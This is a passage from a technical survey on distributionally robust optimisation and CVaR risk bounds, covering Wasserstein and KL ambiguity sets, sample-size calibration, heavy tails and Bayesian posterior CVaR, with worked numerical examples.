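The quadratic 5.30 + 0.326(L − 1.47)² is never below 5.30 + 5 · max(L − 5.30, 0), and the two are equal at 1.47 and 9.13, the two losses of the worst distribution. The quadratic's mean is 5.30 + 0.326 × 11.75 = 9.13, which is also the worst-case CVaR. A reader can verify the bound by checking the inequality between the two functions, without searching through distributions.

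Finding the quadratic can be hard because it must lie above the loss at every possible outcome. For losses made of a few linear pieces, this is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with matrix constraints, which standard solvers can handle at moderate sizes. Other cases can be intractable. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Sim that computing the worst value of λ ln E[e^{L/λ}] over all distributions with a given mean is NP-hard, even when the loss is linear in the outcome, so a problem with few dual variables can still be hard.

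At the other extreme, the worst-case distribution may not depend on the decision at all. If the ambiguity set fixes only the mean and range of a single uncertain quantity, and the loss is convex in that quantity, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the two ends of the range. For a baker who knows only that demand lies between 0 and 100 loaves and averages 50, the worst case is a demand of 0 or 100 with equal probability, however many loaves the baker considers making. DRO then reduces to an ordinary stochastic program. If the loss is concave instead, the worst distribution puts all its probability on a demand of 50, so planning for the average is the robust choice.

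### Wasserstein sets

A Wasserstein ball limits the average distance that probability moves. Earlier methods for such sets relied on global optimisation, which quickly becomes too slow. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, showed that under mild assumptions the problem is equivalent to a finite convex program, and in many cases to a linear one. With data points z₁, …, z_n, the dual is

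worst-case mean = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (1/n) · Σᵢ max over z of [ ℓ(x, z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ ] }

Here λ is the penalty for moving probability by one unit of distance. Each data point moves to where the loss minus λ times the distance moved is highest.

The simplest case treats the ten losses as points on a line, with ℓ(z) = z. Moving a point up by 1 raises the loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of λ. If λ is below 1, every point moves up without limit and the bound is infinite. At λ = 1, moving a point gives no net increase, so the worst-case mean is 3 + r.

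CVaR increases most when the budget is used only to raise losses in the tail. With a budget of r = 0.1 and a tail probability of α = 0.2, the tail losses of 7 and 10 can each rise by 0.5, because moving a fifth of the probability by 0.5 uses the whole budget. This raises the CVaR from 8.5 to 9. In general, the increase is r/α.

The same reasoning covers any loss that is linear in the outcome, such as the loss −x · z of a portfolio with weights x and asset returns z. The largest change in the loss that a move of length 1 can cause is called the dual norm of x, written ‖x‖∗. Then

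worst-case CVaR_α = empirical CVaR_α + (r/α) · ‖x‖∗

Noguer i Alonso (2026) derives this formula in *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* from a result of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn and writes out the resulting program. The program has one extra variable per data point. Depending on the norm, it is a linear program or a second-order cone program, which solvers handle almost as easily.

Because the penalty divides r by α, even a small radius can add a lot to the CVaR. Suppose r is 0.01, one percentage point of return, and α = 0.05, so that r/α = 0.2. If distance is Euclidean, a portfolio with everything in one asset has a dual norm of 1, which adds 20 percentage points to its CVaR. An equal split over four assets has a dual norm of 0.5, which adds only 10, so the penalty is smaller for the more diversified portfolio.

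However, this depends on how the set measures distance. If the distance between two return vectors is the largest change in any single asset, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for every fully invested portfolio without short positions, so all of them receive the same 20 points. The ambiguity set then raises the bound, but the robust portfolio is still the one that minimises empirical CVaR.

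The worst-case mean also has a simple upper bound when the loss isn't linear. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, then with the penalty per unit of distance set to λ = K, no move can raise the loss by more than its penalty. The worst-case mean is therefore at most the empirical mean plus rK. Similarly, the worst-case CVaR is at most the empirical CVaR plus rK/α.

Squared error has no such K because it grows faster than any multiple of the distance, so its worst case over the ball above is infinite. The usual remedy is the type-2 Wasserstein distance, which takes the square root of the average squared distance. If the outcome is a forecast error with mean square m, the dual is easy to solve by hand and gives a worst-case mean square of (√m + r)². For errors equal to the ten losses, m is 18.4, and the worst case at a radius of 0.5 is 22.9.

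Al Taha and Bitar (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, extend this to the CVaR of squared error. When the nominal distribution is a finite list of data points, the best linear forecast can be computed exactly by solving a semidefinite program with one matrix constraint for each point. They trained the forecast on May and June 2013 electricity prices from PJM, an American grid operator, and tested it on July because that month's price spikes exceeded anything in the training data. At α = 0.01, their forecast had a lower out-of-sample CVaR than a robust forecast based on mean squared error at every radius from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, but it was slightly less accurate on ordinary days.

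The comparison provides little evidence about tails. Each data point is a full day of 24 hourly prices, so July supplies 31, and the worst 1% of 31 days is less than one day. Each CVaR in the comparison is therefore the squared error on the forecast's worst day.

### What each family can represent

The three families differ in which errors they can guard against at all. The table below shows how large a ball around the original list must be to include each of three changes to the ten losses.

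| New distribution | KL radius needed | Wasserstein radius needed | In the set with mean 3 and variance 9.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zero becomes a second 10 | 0.069 | 1 | No |
| The 10 becomes an 11 | No radius is enough | 0.1 | No |
| 9.13 with probability 0.2, otherwise 1.47 | No radius is enough | 1.2 | Yes |

A KL ball works well when outcomes become more or less common, such as when the mix of users changes. Like the CVaR set, it cannot add outcomes that have probability zero under the nominal distribution. If the data include a 10 but no 11, for example, every distribution in a KL ball around the empirical distribution gives 11 probability zero. Centring the ball on a smooth fitted model avoids this problem because the model gives every outcome in its range some probability.

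Some other divergences allow outcomes that aren't in the data. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish those that stay finite when probability is placed outside the data, such as total variation and the KL divergence with its arguments reversed. For the learner whose five draws contained nothing above 4, a reversed KL ball with r = 0.05 can put up to 4.9% on a loss of 10. But someone first has to specify that a loss of 10 is possible, since the worst-case distribution places the new probability on the worst outcome listed as possible, no matter how far it is from the data. Many authors restrict the sets to outcomes in the data, which makes the bound smaller but means it again ignores losses that weren't observed.

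Wasserstein balls need a meaningful distance between outcomes. Prices and demand have a natural one, but for patients or sentences the modeller has to choose one, and as the portfolio example showed, that choice can determine whether robustness affects the decision. Moment sets need neither a distance nor a nominal distribution, but they exclude any change in the mean unless they allow a margin of error around the moments.

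### Large data sets

Linear and semidefinite programs become impractical with millions of examples. Machine learning normally relies on stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few random examples at each step. This works for an average loss because the estimate is correct on average. In DRO, an example's weight depends on how its loss compares with all the others, so an estimate from a few examples is biased.

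Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, accept the bias and bound it. At each iteration, their method draws a small random batch of n examples and finds the worst-case weights within that batch. For CVaR, these weights are equal on the αn largest losses and zero on the rest. The method then averages the gradients with these weights and takes a step.

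The bias is always downwards because the threshold t is chosen to minimise the estimate on the batch, just as the decision is chosen to minimise estimated loss in the optimiser's curse. For the ten losses at α = 0.2, the CVaR of a batch of five is its largest loss, which averages 6.99, compared with a CVaR of 8.5 for the full set. With batches of ten, the average batch CVaR is 7.53. Levy and colleagues prove that the bias for CVaR shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn), and at least as fast as 1/n when the loss distribution has no large gaps. Neither rate depends on the size of the full data set.

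They compare methods by the number of gradients needed to get within ε of the best robust objective, for losses that are convex in x and have bounded slopes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the results for CVaR on N examples are:

| Method | Gradients needed |
|---|---|
| Gradient steps using all the data | N/ε² |
| Stochastic gradients on x and t together | 1/(α²ε²) |
| Levy and colleagues' best method | 1/(αε²) |

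They also prove that no method based on sampled gradients can improve on the last rate by more than logarithmic factors. The factor 1/α reflects how rarely a random example falls in the tail, which is one time in twenty at α = 0.05.

The best rate requires a refinement called multilevel Monte Carlo. It picks the batch size at random, where each doubling of the size is half as likely as the last. It computes the gradient on the whole batch, subtracts the average of the gradients on its two halves, and scales up the difference to compensate for how rarely that batch size is drawn. Adding this correction to a small-batch gradient gives an estimate with the same average as the gradient on a very large batch, while the average amount of computation grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size.

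A χ² ball with a fixed radius is harder, because the gradient's variance may not shrink as the batch grows. Levy and colleagues penalise divergence with a multiplier λ, as in the dual, and optimise x and λ together. Their bound for this case is proportional to r/ε³.

In experiments with linear models for digit recognition and for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the batch methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradients than methods using all the data. Plain batches worked better than the multilevel refinement, whose estimates were noisier. The error from batching was negligible in these experiments even with batches of ten. That size is not enough for every problem, since a batch of ten still understates the CVaR of the ten losses by about 1. If the understatement is similar for all decisions, it has little effect on which one is chosen. But the batch value is still unsafe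 as an upper bound, so the final decision's risk needs a separate calculation on the full data.

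## How large must an ambiguity set be for its bound to hold?

The calculations so far used a given radius r. For the worst-case mean to be an upper bound on the true risk, r must depend on the sample size n and the failure probability δ the decision-maker will accept.

### The coverage argument

A ball centred on the empirical distribution moves with the data, and for some samples it will miss P*. Suppose r is large enough for the ball to contain P* with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. Whenever it does, the worst-case mean is an upper bound on the true risk of every decision at once, including the one the optimiser selects. The chance that the bound fails for any decision is therefore at most δ, however many decisions there are. The same holds for the worst-case CVaR. (A radius can also come from a posterior, with a guarantee of a different kind.)

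Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credits Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn with the first finite-sample guarantee for Wasserstein balls. Their radius is of order n^(−1/max(2, d)), where n is the sample size and d is the dimension of the outcome. When d > 2, halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data.

A volume argument shows why a better proof would not help. Let P* be uniform on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and measure the distance between two points by their largest difference in any coordinate. The points within distance s of n data points fill at most n(2s)^d of the cube. Turning the empirical distribution into P* means carrying probability to every part of the cube from a data point, and averaging the distance to the nearest one gives

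Wasserstein distance ≥ ½ · d/(d + 1) · n^(−1/d)

This holds even if the data points form a perfect grid. A ball that covers P* needs at least the following radius:

| Dimensions | 1 data point | 1,000 data points | 1,000,000 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.011 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In twenty dimensions, an ambiguity set built from a million data points still needs half the radius of one built from a single point at the centre. The survey *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) calls this curse of dimensionality fundamental and describes the rate at which the radius shrinks with more data as essentially optimal.

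The resulting margin is far larger than a single decision requires. If a loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it varies by at most 1 over the whole cube. With a thousand data points in twenty dimensions, a covering ball can add 0.34 or more to the mean of such a loss. For a single decision fixed in advance, with the same number of points, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a margin of only 0.039 at δ = 0.05 in any number of dimensions.

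### Why a smaller set can be enough

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* points out that the bound is valid if the ball contains the true distribution P*, but can also hold when P* lies outside it. The bound on a decision fails only if the decision's worst-case mean loss over the ball is below its true mean loss.

Treat the ten losses as points z on a line, and suppose that a poor estimate puts all its probability on z = 3. The radius needed for a valid bound depends on the loss:

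- For ℓ(z) = z, the estimated mean of 3 is already correct, so r = 0 is enough.
- For ℓ(z) = max(z − 5, 0), the estimated mean is 0 and the true mean is 0.7, so r must be 0.7.
- For ℓ(z) = |z − 3|, the estimated mean is 0 and the true mean is 2.4, so r must be 2.4.

The Wasserstein distance between the estimate and the truth is also 2.4. The two values match because a Wasserstein ball contains P* exactly when its bound holds for every loss that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. In high dimensions this class includes very jagged functions, such as the distance to the nearest data point, and these functions are why the radius shrinks so slowly. A decision problem usually involves a much smaller class of losses.

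### Radii of order n^(−1/2)

Gao starts with a single loss whose greatest slope is K. The sample average can fall Kρ below the true mean only if the data resemble a sample from a distribution Q whose mean loss is lower by that amount. The probability of this is at most e^(−n·KL(Q‖P*)), where P* is the true distribution and Q is the nearest such distribution in KL divergence. Because the loss has slope at most K, Q must also be at a Wasserstein distance of at least ρ from P*.

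The argument then needs a link between the two distances. Gao assumes that, for some constant τ, every Q satisfies

Wasserstein distance(Q, P*) ≤ √( τ · KL(Q‖P*) )

The KL divergence is then at least ρ²/τ, so the probability of such a shortfall is at most e^(−nρ²/τ). Setting this equal to δ gives

ρ = √( τ · ln(1/δ) / n )

The dimension of the outcome appears only through τ. The assumption holds for any bounded outcome, with τ equal to twice the squared diameter of its range. It also holds for unbounded outcomes with tails about as thin as a normal distribution's, but not for those with heavier tails.

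With this radius, the bound holds for one decision. For M candidate decisions, ln(M/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). For a continuous range of decisions, Gao covers the range with balls of radius 1/n. The logarithm of the number of balls needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters k, so the ambiguity set's radius is of order √(k/n), up to logarithmic factors. The loss must vary smoothly with the decision, and the bound needs an added term of order 1/n.

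The advantage appears only with enough data. For the same twenty-dimensional cube, and a decision with twenty parameters in a range of diameter 1, Gao's radius at δ = 0.05 is 0.024 with a million data points, a tenth of the smallest covering radius. With a thousand data points it is 0.56, more than half the diameter of the cube and too large to be useful. A sharper analysis in the same paper replaces the count with a measure of how well the losses can fit random noise, which removes the dependence on dimension in some of Gao's examples.

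Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, seek a guarantee for the decision instead of the risk. They look for the smallest ball that contains at least one distribution, not necessarily P*, under which the truly best decision x* would be optimal. When estimating a mean under squared error, for example, x* is the true mean. The nearest distribution with that mean comes from shifting every data point by the same amount, so the required radius is the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. This distance shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any fixed number of dimensions. They set r to the value that this distance exceeds with probability δ.

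For linear regression, the method gives an explicit penalty for the square-root LASSO, a standard estimator that penalises large coefficients. With a thousand observations at δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.26 for 20 predictors and 0.37 for 2,000. In experiments, this penalty performed about as well as one chosen by cross-validation, which tries many penalties on held-out data. However, the general theory is asymptotic and keeps the dimension fixed while n grows. It also guarantees that the robust decision lies in a region that contains x* with probability close to 1 − δ, which is different from guaranteeing an upper bound.

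### Calibrating a KL ball by empirical likelihood

A KL ball around the empirical distribution contains only distributions supported on the observed data, so it cannot contain a continuous P* at any radius. Such a ball can still give a sensible bound.

In a large sample, the true mean of a fixed loss exceeds the sample mean by more than z standard deviations divided by √n with probability about δ, where z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The worst-case mean over a small KL ball is about √(2r) standard deviations above the sample mean. The two margins agree when

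r = z²/(2n)

For a thousand observations this is 0.00135. Empirical likelihood, which Art Owen developed in the 1980s, builds confidence intervals from reweightings of the data in much the same way. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) extended it to optimisation in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*. Under regularity conditions that include a unique best decision, the probability that the lowest worst-case mean is at least the lowest achievable true risk approaches 1 − δ as n grows.

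The ball can be this small because its bound has to hold for only one number. With ten known possible outcomes, a ball that had to contain all their true probabilities would need a large-sample radius of 16.9/(2n) instead of 2.7/(2n), which would make the margin 2.5 times as wide. With more possible outcomes, both the gap and the loss in average performance would grow.

The calibration can fail in small samples. Five draws from the ten losses are all 2 or less with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. No reweighting of such a sample can raise its mean to the true mean of 3, so no radius can bring the failure probability down to 5%.

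### Estimating CVaR from a few tail losses

Sampling error is a bigger problem for CVaR than for the mean, because few data points fall in the tail. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the estimate is the average of the ten largest losses. A loss of 1,000 with probability 1 in 10,000 will be missing from about 90% of such samples, but it makes up a hundredth of the tail and so adds 10 to the true CVaR.

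An upper bound requires some assumption about losses outside the sample. The simplest is that losses never exceed a known maximum b. Pariente and Indelman present two bounds that use this assumption, for a sample of independent losses from a fixed decision.

Thomas and Learned-Miller proved one such bound in 2019. Let η = √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of losses at or below every threshold is at most η smaller than the share in the sample. The bound is the CVaR of the sample after moving probability η from its smallest losses to b. This is also a worst case over an ambiguity set, but here the set is only meant to allow for sampling error.

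Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains the ten losses in equal proportions, and b = 10. At δ = 0.05, η is 0.039. For α = 0.2, the worst fifth then has probability 0.139 on the loss of 10 and 0.061 on the loss of 7, so the bound is 9.08, compared with a true CVaR of 8.5.

At α = 0.01 the same sample size is useless, because η is larger than the whole tail and the bound is simply b. It stays there until n reaches about 15,000. Brown's bound, from 2007, requires a continuous distribution between known limits a and b:

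CVaR_α ≤ estimate + (b − a) · √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (αn) )

With n = 1,000, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the margin in Brown's bound is 1.43 times the range of possible losses, so this bound is useless too. Pariente and Indelman describe Thomas and Learned-Miller's later bound as tighter, but it isn't always. With 10,000 observations and the same α and δ, Brown's margin falls to 45% of the range, while Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is still b, the largest possible loss.

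Both bounds hold for a decision chosen without looking at the sample, so applying either one to a decision picked by an optimiser requires data the optimiser did not use.

### Heavy tails and corrupted data

Many losses have no known maximum. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the mean of L^(1+λ) is at most M, for some λ between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the excess CVaR of the decision with the lowest estimated CVaR is

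(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ))

They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate under this assumption. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data if λ = 1 and 1,000 times as much if λ = 1/2.

In this example, λ = 1/2 and M = 1. The loss is 400 with probability 1/8,000 and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 5. The CVaR estimated from a sample of 1,000 is 0 with probability 88% and at least 40 otherwise.

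This example contradicts the preprint's first theorem as printed, which implies that the estimate should exceed the true CVaR by more than 34.9 in at most 1% of samples. Here it does so in almost 12%. The theorem also limits overestimates, whereas an upper bound on risk requires a limit on underestimates. Even a correct margin of 34.9 would be useless at this sample size, because M alone limits the CVaR to (M/α)^(1/(1+λ)), or 21.5, without any data. The rate is a fair guide to how much data is needed when tails are heavy, but the printed formula should not be used to certify a decision.

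Mulumudi and colleagues also consider data in which someone has corrupted a fraction ε of the observations without seeing the sample beforehand. Their estimator divides the data into blocks, caps extreme losses, averages within each block and takes the median of the block averages. It then minimises over the threshold t as usual. The corruption adds an error of order (Mε)^(λ/(1+λ))/α, which more data cannot reduce. With λ = 1/2 and M = 1, corrupting 1% of the observations adds 0.22/α, ignoring constants. They acknowledge that the method isn't directly practical in high dimensions.

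Heavy tails can also make the choice of decision unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a problem with two decisions, one strictly better, in which changing a single observation can reverse the choice. For λ = 1/2, the probability of drawing a sample this sensitive shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

### Fitting the set to the context

The methods above use one ambiguity set for every case. But many decisions start from a forecast that depends on a context x, such as the weather before a power cut, and the forecast may be accurate in some contexts and badly wrong in others. A single radius then has to be large enough for the contexts where the forecast is worst.

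*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses held-out data to correct the ambiguity set in each context x. For each held-out pair of context and outcome, the method computes the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecast is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every context. Where they are spread unevenly, a second model learns their distribution as a function of x.

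Suppose the forecast gives a 90% chance that an outage lasts at most 10 hours, but in similar contexts only 70% of outages were that short. The correction therefore moves the forecast's 70% point up to 10 hours. Doing this at every probability level gives a map from original outcomes to corrected ones. Zhou and colleagues apply this map to every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the forecast, which moves the ball's centre and changes the distance that defines it. Finding the worst case is still a linear program if the map and the loss are piecewise linear.

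For a single numerical outcome in an interval of length Δ, the corrected set contains P* with probability at least 1 − δ if the radius is

r = Δ · [ error of the learned correction + √( ln(4/δ)/(2m) ) ]

With probability 1 − δ/2, the error term bounds the largest mistake in the learned probabilities at context x. The second term comes from representing the forecast by m random scenarios. Using evenly spaced quantiles instead reduces it to 1/(2m).

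The lowest worst-case mean is then a risk certificate, meaning that it bounds the true risk of the chosen decision from above with probability at least 1 − δ. The gap between this certificate and the lowest achievable risk goes to zero as the two errors vanish. With an ordinary Wasserstein ball around a refitted forecast, the gap is not guaranteed to go to zero if the forecasting family is wrong, because the ball's radius must stay at least as large as the family's remaining error.

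The certificate requires a bounded outcome with continuous, strictly increasing distribution functions, and a loss with a bounded slope. The held-out pairs must be independent draws from the distribution in which the decision will be used, and separate from the data used for the forecast. The hardest requirement is a valid error bound for the learned correction. Zhou and colleagues give one for a simple method that uses only held-out cases with nearby contexts. With 100 such cases and δ = 0.05, sampling error alone is 0.136, so the radius is at least 6.5 hours for outages of up to 48 hours. The number of nearby cases also falls quickly as the context gains dimensions, which brings back the curse of dimensionality.

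Zhou and colleagues tested the method, but not the certificate, in four simulations. They applied a normal forecast to outcomes with a shifted mean, a local rise in variance, a skewed distribution or a rare group of very high values. They measured regret, the expected loss above that of the best possible decision. When only the mean had shifted, refitting the forecast eventually did about as well as the new method. In the other three cases the correction gave lower regret, and also changing the ball's distance measure helped most with the rare high outcomes.

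They also used outage records from an electric utility in Indianapolis, taking a weighted subset of 6,624 outages from six representative substations and making monthly decisions from January 2017 to August 2024. The corrected methods had lower and steadier regret over most of the period than Wasserstein methods with a fixed or refitted forecast.

In both sets of experiments, the radius was set using past or validation data, with the aim of keeping average losses in small groups below the robust value 90% of the time. This is a weaker condition than requiring the ambiguity set to contain P*. The outage study also used some of the same data to fit the forecast and to learn the correction. The results are evidence that the correction improves decisions, but they don't show how tight or reliable the certificate would be at the radius the theorem requires.

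### After the distribution changes

All these guarantees assume that the data come from the distribution under which the decision will be used. Some still hold if that distribution later changes, provided the margin grows with the size of the change.

Wasserstein coverage is the simplest to adapt to a change in distribution. If a ball of radius r covers the old distribution and the new one is within distance s of it, increasing the radius to r + s covers the new one. Gao's bounds carry over in the same way, because a change of size s can raise the mean of a loss by at most Ks. In the running example, one of the two zeros becomes a second 10, so s is 1.

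The empirical-likelihood radius gives almost no protection against the shift, since it shrinks to zero as n grows. For the ten losses and n = 1,000, it adds about 0.16 to the mean, while the shift adds 1. Adding a second KL radius to cover the shift isn't valid either, because KL divergences don't obey the triangle inequality.

By the dual form of CVaR, an upper bound on the old CVaR also covers the new mean if no outcome has become more than 1/α times as likely, which is five times for the bound of 9.08 computed above. The bound does not cover the new CVaR. If a fraction η of the probability can move anywhere in the range of losses, the CVaR can rise by up to η/α times that range. At α = 0.01, moving 1% of the probability can therefore raise the CVaR to the maximum loss.

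Diagnostic transport can correct a shift that happened before the held-out data were collected. In the simulation with a shifted mean, Zhou and colleagues trained the forecast on the old population and drew the held-out data from the new one. A shift after calibration invalidates the certificate unless the radius includes an allowance for it. The size of that allowance cannot be estimated from the sample and has to come from other evidence, such as changes seen in earlier years.

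## What does CVaR over a Bayesian posterior guarantee?

A posterior gives every candidate model a weight, so a decision-maker can guard against unfavourable models by choosing a tail fraction α instead of a radius. Whether the resulting CVaR is an upper bound on the true expected loss depends mainly on the true model's posterior weight.

### Bayesian risk optimisation

Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, start from the expected loss of a decision x under each model θ:

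H(x, θ) = E_θ[ ℓ(x, Z) ]

Since θ is uncertain, H(x, θ) is a random number whose distribution comes from the posterior. Bayesian risk optimisation applies a risk measure to this number and picks the x with the lowest result. Wu and colleagues study the mean, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, VaR and CVaR. They present the method as a middle ground between ignoring uncertainty about the distribution and fixating on the worst case. (Their α is the confidence level, so their 0.95 is α = 0.05 here.)

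Suppose three models have posterior masses 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a decision has expected losses of 1, 3 and 10 under them. The posterior mean loss is 2.3. The worst fifth of the posterior consists of the third model and half of the second, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 is (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. The worst tenth consists of the third model alone, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. The VaR is 3 at both levels.

Qian, Wang and Wen (2015), in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, proposed a more general scheme that applies an inner risk measure to the outcomes under each model and an outer one to the uncertainty about the model. The problem stays convex when both measures and the loss are convex. Bayesian risk optimisation is the case in which the inner measure is the mean. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same construction to an agent's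 expected return and calls it "Bayesian epistemic CVaR". *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses CVaR over the posterior as a constraint, requiring its value for each constraint function to be at most zero.

### CVaR over models and CVaR over outcomes

H(x, θ) averages away the randomness of outcomes within each model. To see what this leaves out, suppose that every loss in the example is either 0 or 20. The probability of losing 20 is then 5%, 15% or 50%, depending on the model, and the CVaR of outcomes at α = 0.2 is 5, 15 or 20. There are several ways to combine the two levels:

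| Quantity, with α = 0.2 for each CVaR | Value |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean of the expected loss | 2.3 |
| CVaR over models of the expected loss | 6.5 |
| Posterior mean of the models' outcome CVaRs | 8.5 |
| CVaR of outcomes under the posterior predictive | 11.5 |
| CVaR over models of the models' outcome CVaRs | 17.5 |

Bayesian risk optimisation, when it uses CVaR, takes the CVaR of the expected loss over the posterior (6.5). *Bayesian Quantile-Based Portfolio Selection* (2020) takes the CVaR of portfolio returns under the posterior predictive (11.5). Qian and colleagues' CVaR-CVaR model is a nested CVaR, which computes the CVaR of the loss for each parameter value and then takes the CVaR of those results over the posterior (17.5).

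The dual form explains most of this ordering. The predictive CVaR is the highest mean loss we can get by reweighting pairs of a model and an outcome without multiplying any pair's probability by more than 1/α. Reweighting only the models, or only the outcomes within each model, is a special case, so the predictive CVaR is never below the values these give (6.5 and 8.5 here), whatever the loss distributions. The nested CVaR is never below those two values either, because it allows both kinds of reweighting at once, which can multiply a pair's probability by up to 1/α² = 25.

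Even so, the nested CVaR can be smaller than the predictive one. Take two equally likely models. Under the first, the loss is always 5. Under the second, it is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Both have an outcome CVaR of 5 at α = 0.2, so the nested CVaR is 5. The worst fifth of the pooled outcomes consists of all the 10s (5% of the total) and some of the 5s (15% of the total), so the predictive CVaR is 6.25. The predictive CVaR is larger because its reweighting can reduce the second model's total weight while putting all the remaining weight on the loss of 10. The nested CVaR doesn't allow this because it limits how much an outcome's probability can grow within each model.

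Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, find the same relations with training samples in place of models. A retailer that retrains an ordering rule many times can take the CVaR of the losses pooled over all deployments, or average the CVaRs of the separate decisions. The pooled CVaR is at least as large as the average, but it can be larger or smaller than a nested CVaR. In their numerical examples with rules that minimise estimated risk, the difference between the pooled and averaged CVaRs made up about 74% to 97% of the excess over the best achievable CVaR. Evaluating each decision on its own would miss this difference.

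Whether to apply CVaR to the loss itself or to the expected loss under each model depends on how often the decision will be used. If the three-model decision is used once, the CVaR of its loss is 11.5. If it is used ten times under the same unknown model, the CVaR of the average loss is about 7.6, because high and low losses partly cancel. With unlimited use it falls to 6.5, which reflects only uncertainty about the model. Likewise, a simulation that draws models from the posterior and estimates each expected loss from only ten outcomes will give about 7.6 instead of 6.5. *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) develops gradient methods for the VaR and CVaR forms of the problem.

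### When posterior CVaR is an upper bound

The CVaR over models is the highest weighted average of their expected losses when no model's weight exceeds its posterior mass divided by α. If the true model has posterior mass of at least α, its limit is at least 1, so all the weight can go to it. Hence

true expected loss ≤ posterior CVaR_α, if the true model's posterior mass is at least α

This is the earlier argument about subpopulations, with models in place of groups of users, and it holds for every decision at once.

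At α = 0.2, the condition holds for the first two models, whose expected losses of 1 and 3 are below the CVaR of 6.5. The third model's mass of 0.1 is too small, and if that model is true, the bound fails because the expected loss is 10. Lowering α to 0.11 raises the CVaR only to 9.4, which is still below 10. At α = 0.1, the bound covers all three models.

VaR covers the same two models at α = 0.2 with a smaller number, 3. In general, a true model with mass above α cannot have an expected loss above the VaR, because the models beyond the VaR have a total mass of at most α. But the VaR gives no protection once the mass is too small, since it ignores the size of the losses beyond it. For losses that are never negative, the CVaR dual gives a weaker bound in this case:

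true expected loss ≤ (α / posterior mass of the true model) · posterior CVaR_α

With half the required mass, the true expected loss is at most twice the CVaR. In the original example, this bound is 13 and the true expected loss is 10.

For a decision-maker who trusts the prior and the model family, the CVaR is also an upper bound on the expected loss that fails with posterior probability at most α. This is because the expected loss exceeds the VaR with posterior probability at most α, and the CVaR is never below the VaR. The bound holds even if the decision was chosen from the data, because the posterior already accounts for those data. But this probability describes the decision-maker's beliefs, so if the prior gives the true model too little weight, the bound can fail much more often than a fraction α of the time.

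### How low can the true model's posterior mass fall?

Because the true model is unknown, nobody can check its posterior mass. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound on this mass that holds with high probability. The bound applies to a finite or countable set of models in which the true model has prior mass p > 0.

By Bayes' rule, the inverse of the true model's posterior mass is

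W = (1/p) · Σⱼ (prior mass of model j) · (probability of the data under j) / (probability of the data under the true model)

A new observation multiplies the ratio for each model j by the observation's probability under model j divided by its probability under the true model. When the true model generates the data, this factor is at most 1 on average, since the true probabilities cancel and those of model j sum to at most 1. So W does not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

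As a check, suppose the true probability of a severe loss is 0.2, the only rival model puts it at 0.05, and each model has prior mass 0.5. W starts at 2. A severe loss lowers it to 1.25 and any other outcome raises it to 2.1875, so its average after one observation is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 2.1875 = 2. A learner who sees no severe loss in five draws gives the true model a posterior mass of only 0.30.

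Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the probability that such a process ever rises far above its starting value. A gambler who plays fair games and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. W has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value of 1/p, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior mass always stays above δp. For the two models above and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.025. The mass would fall below it if the first 22 observations included no severe loss, which has a probability of 0.7%.

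Choosing α = δp satisfies the condition for the CVaR bound. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true expected loss ≤ posterior CVaR_δp, for every decision and at all times

This combined bound is derived from Bengio and colleagues' result and the CVaR dual, and is not a published theorem. Their own bounds are on the probability of harm, are meant for vetoing actions at run time, and use a maximum over plausible models. A model counts as plausible if its mass is at least α times the combined mass of itself and all more probable models. In the three-model example at α = 0.2, the first two models qualify, and the maximum is 3.

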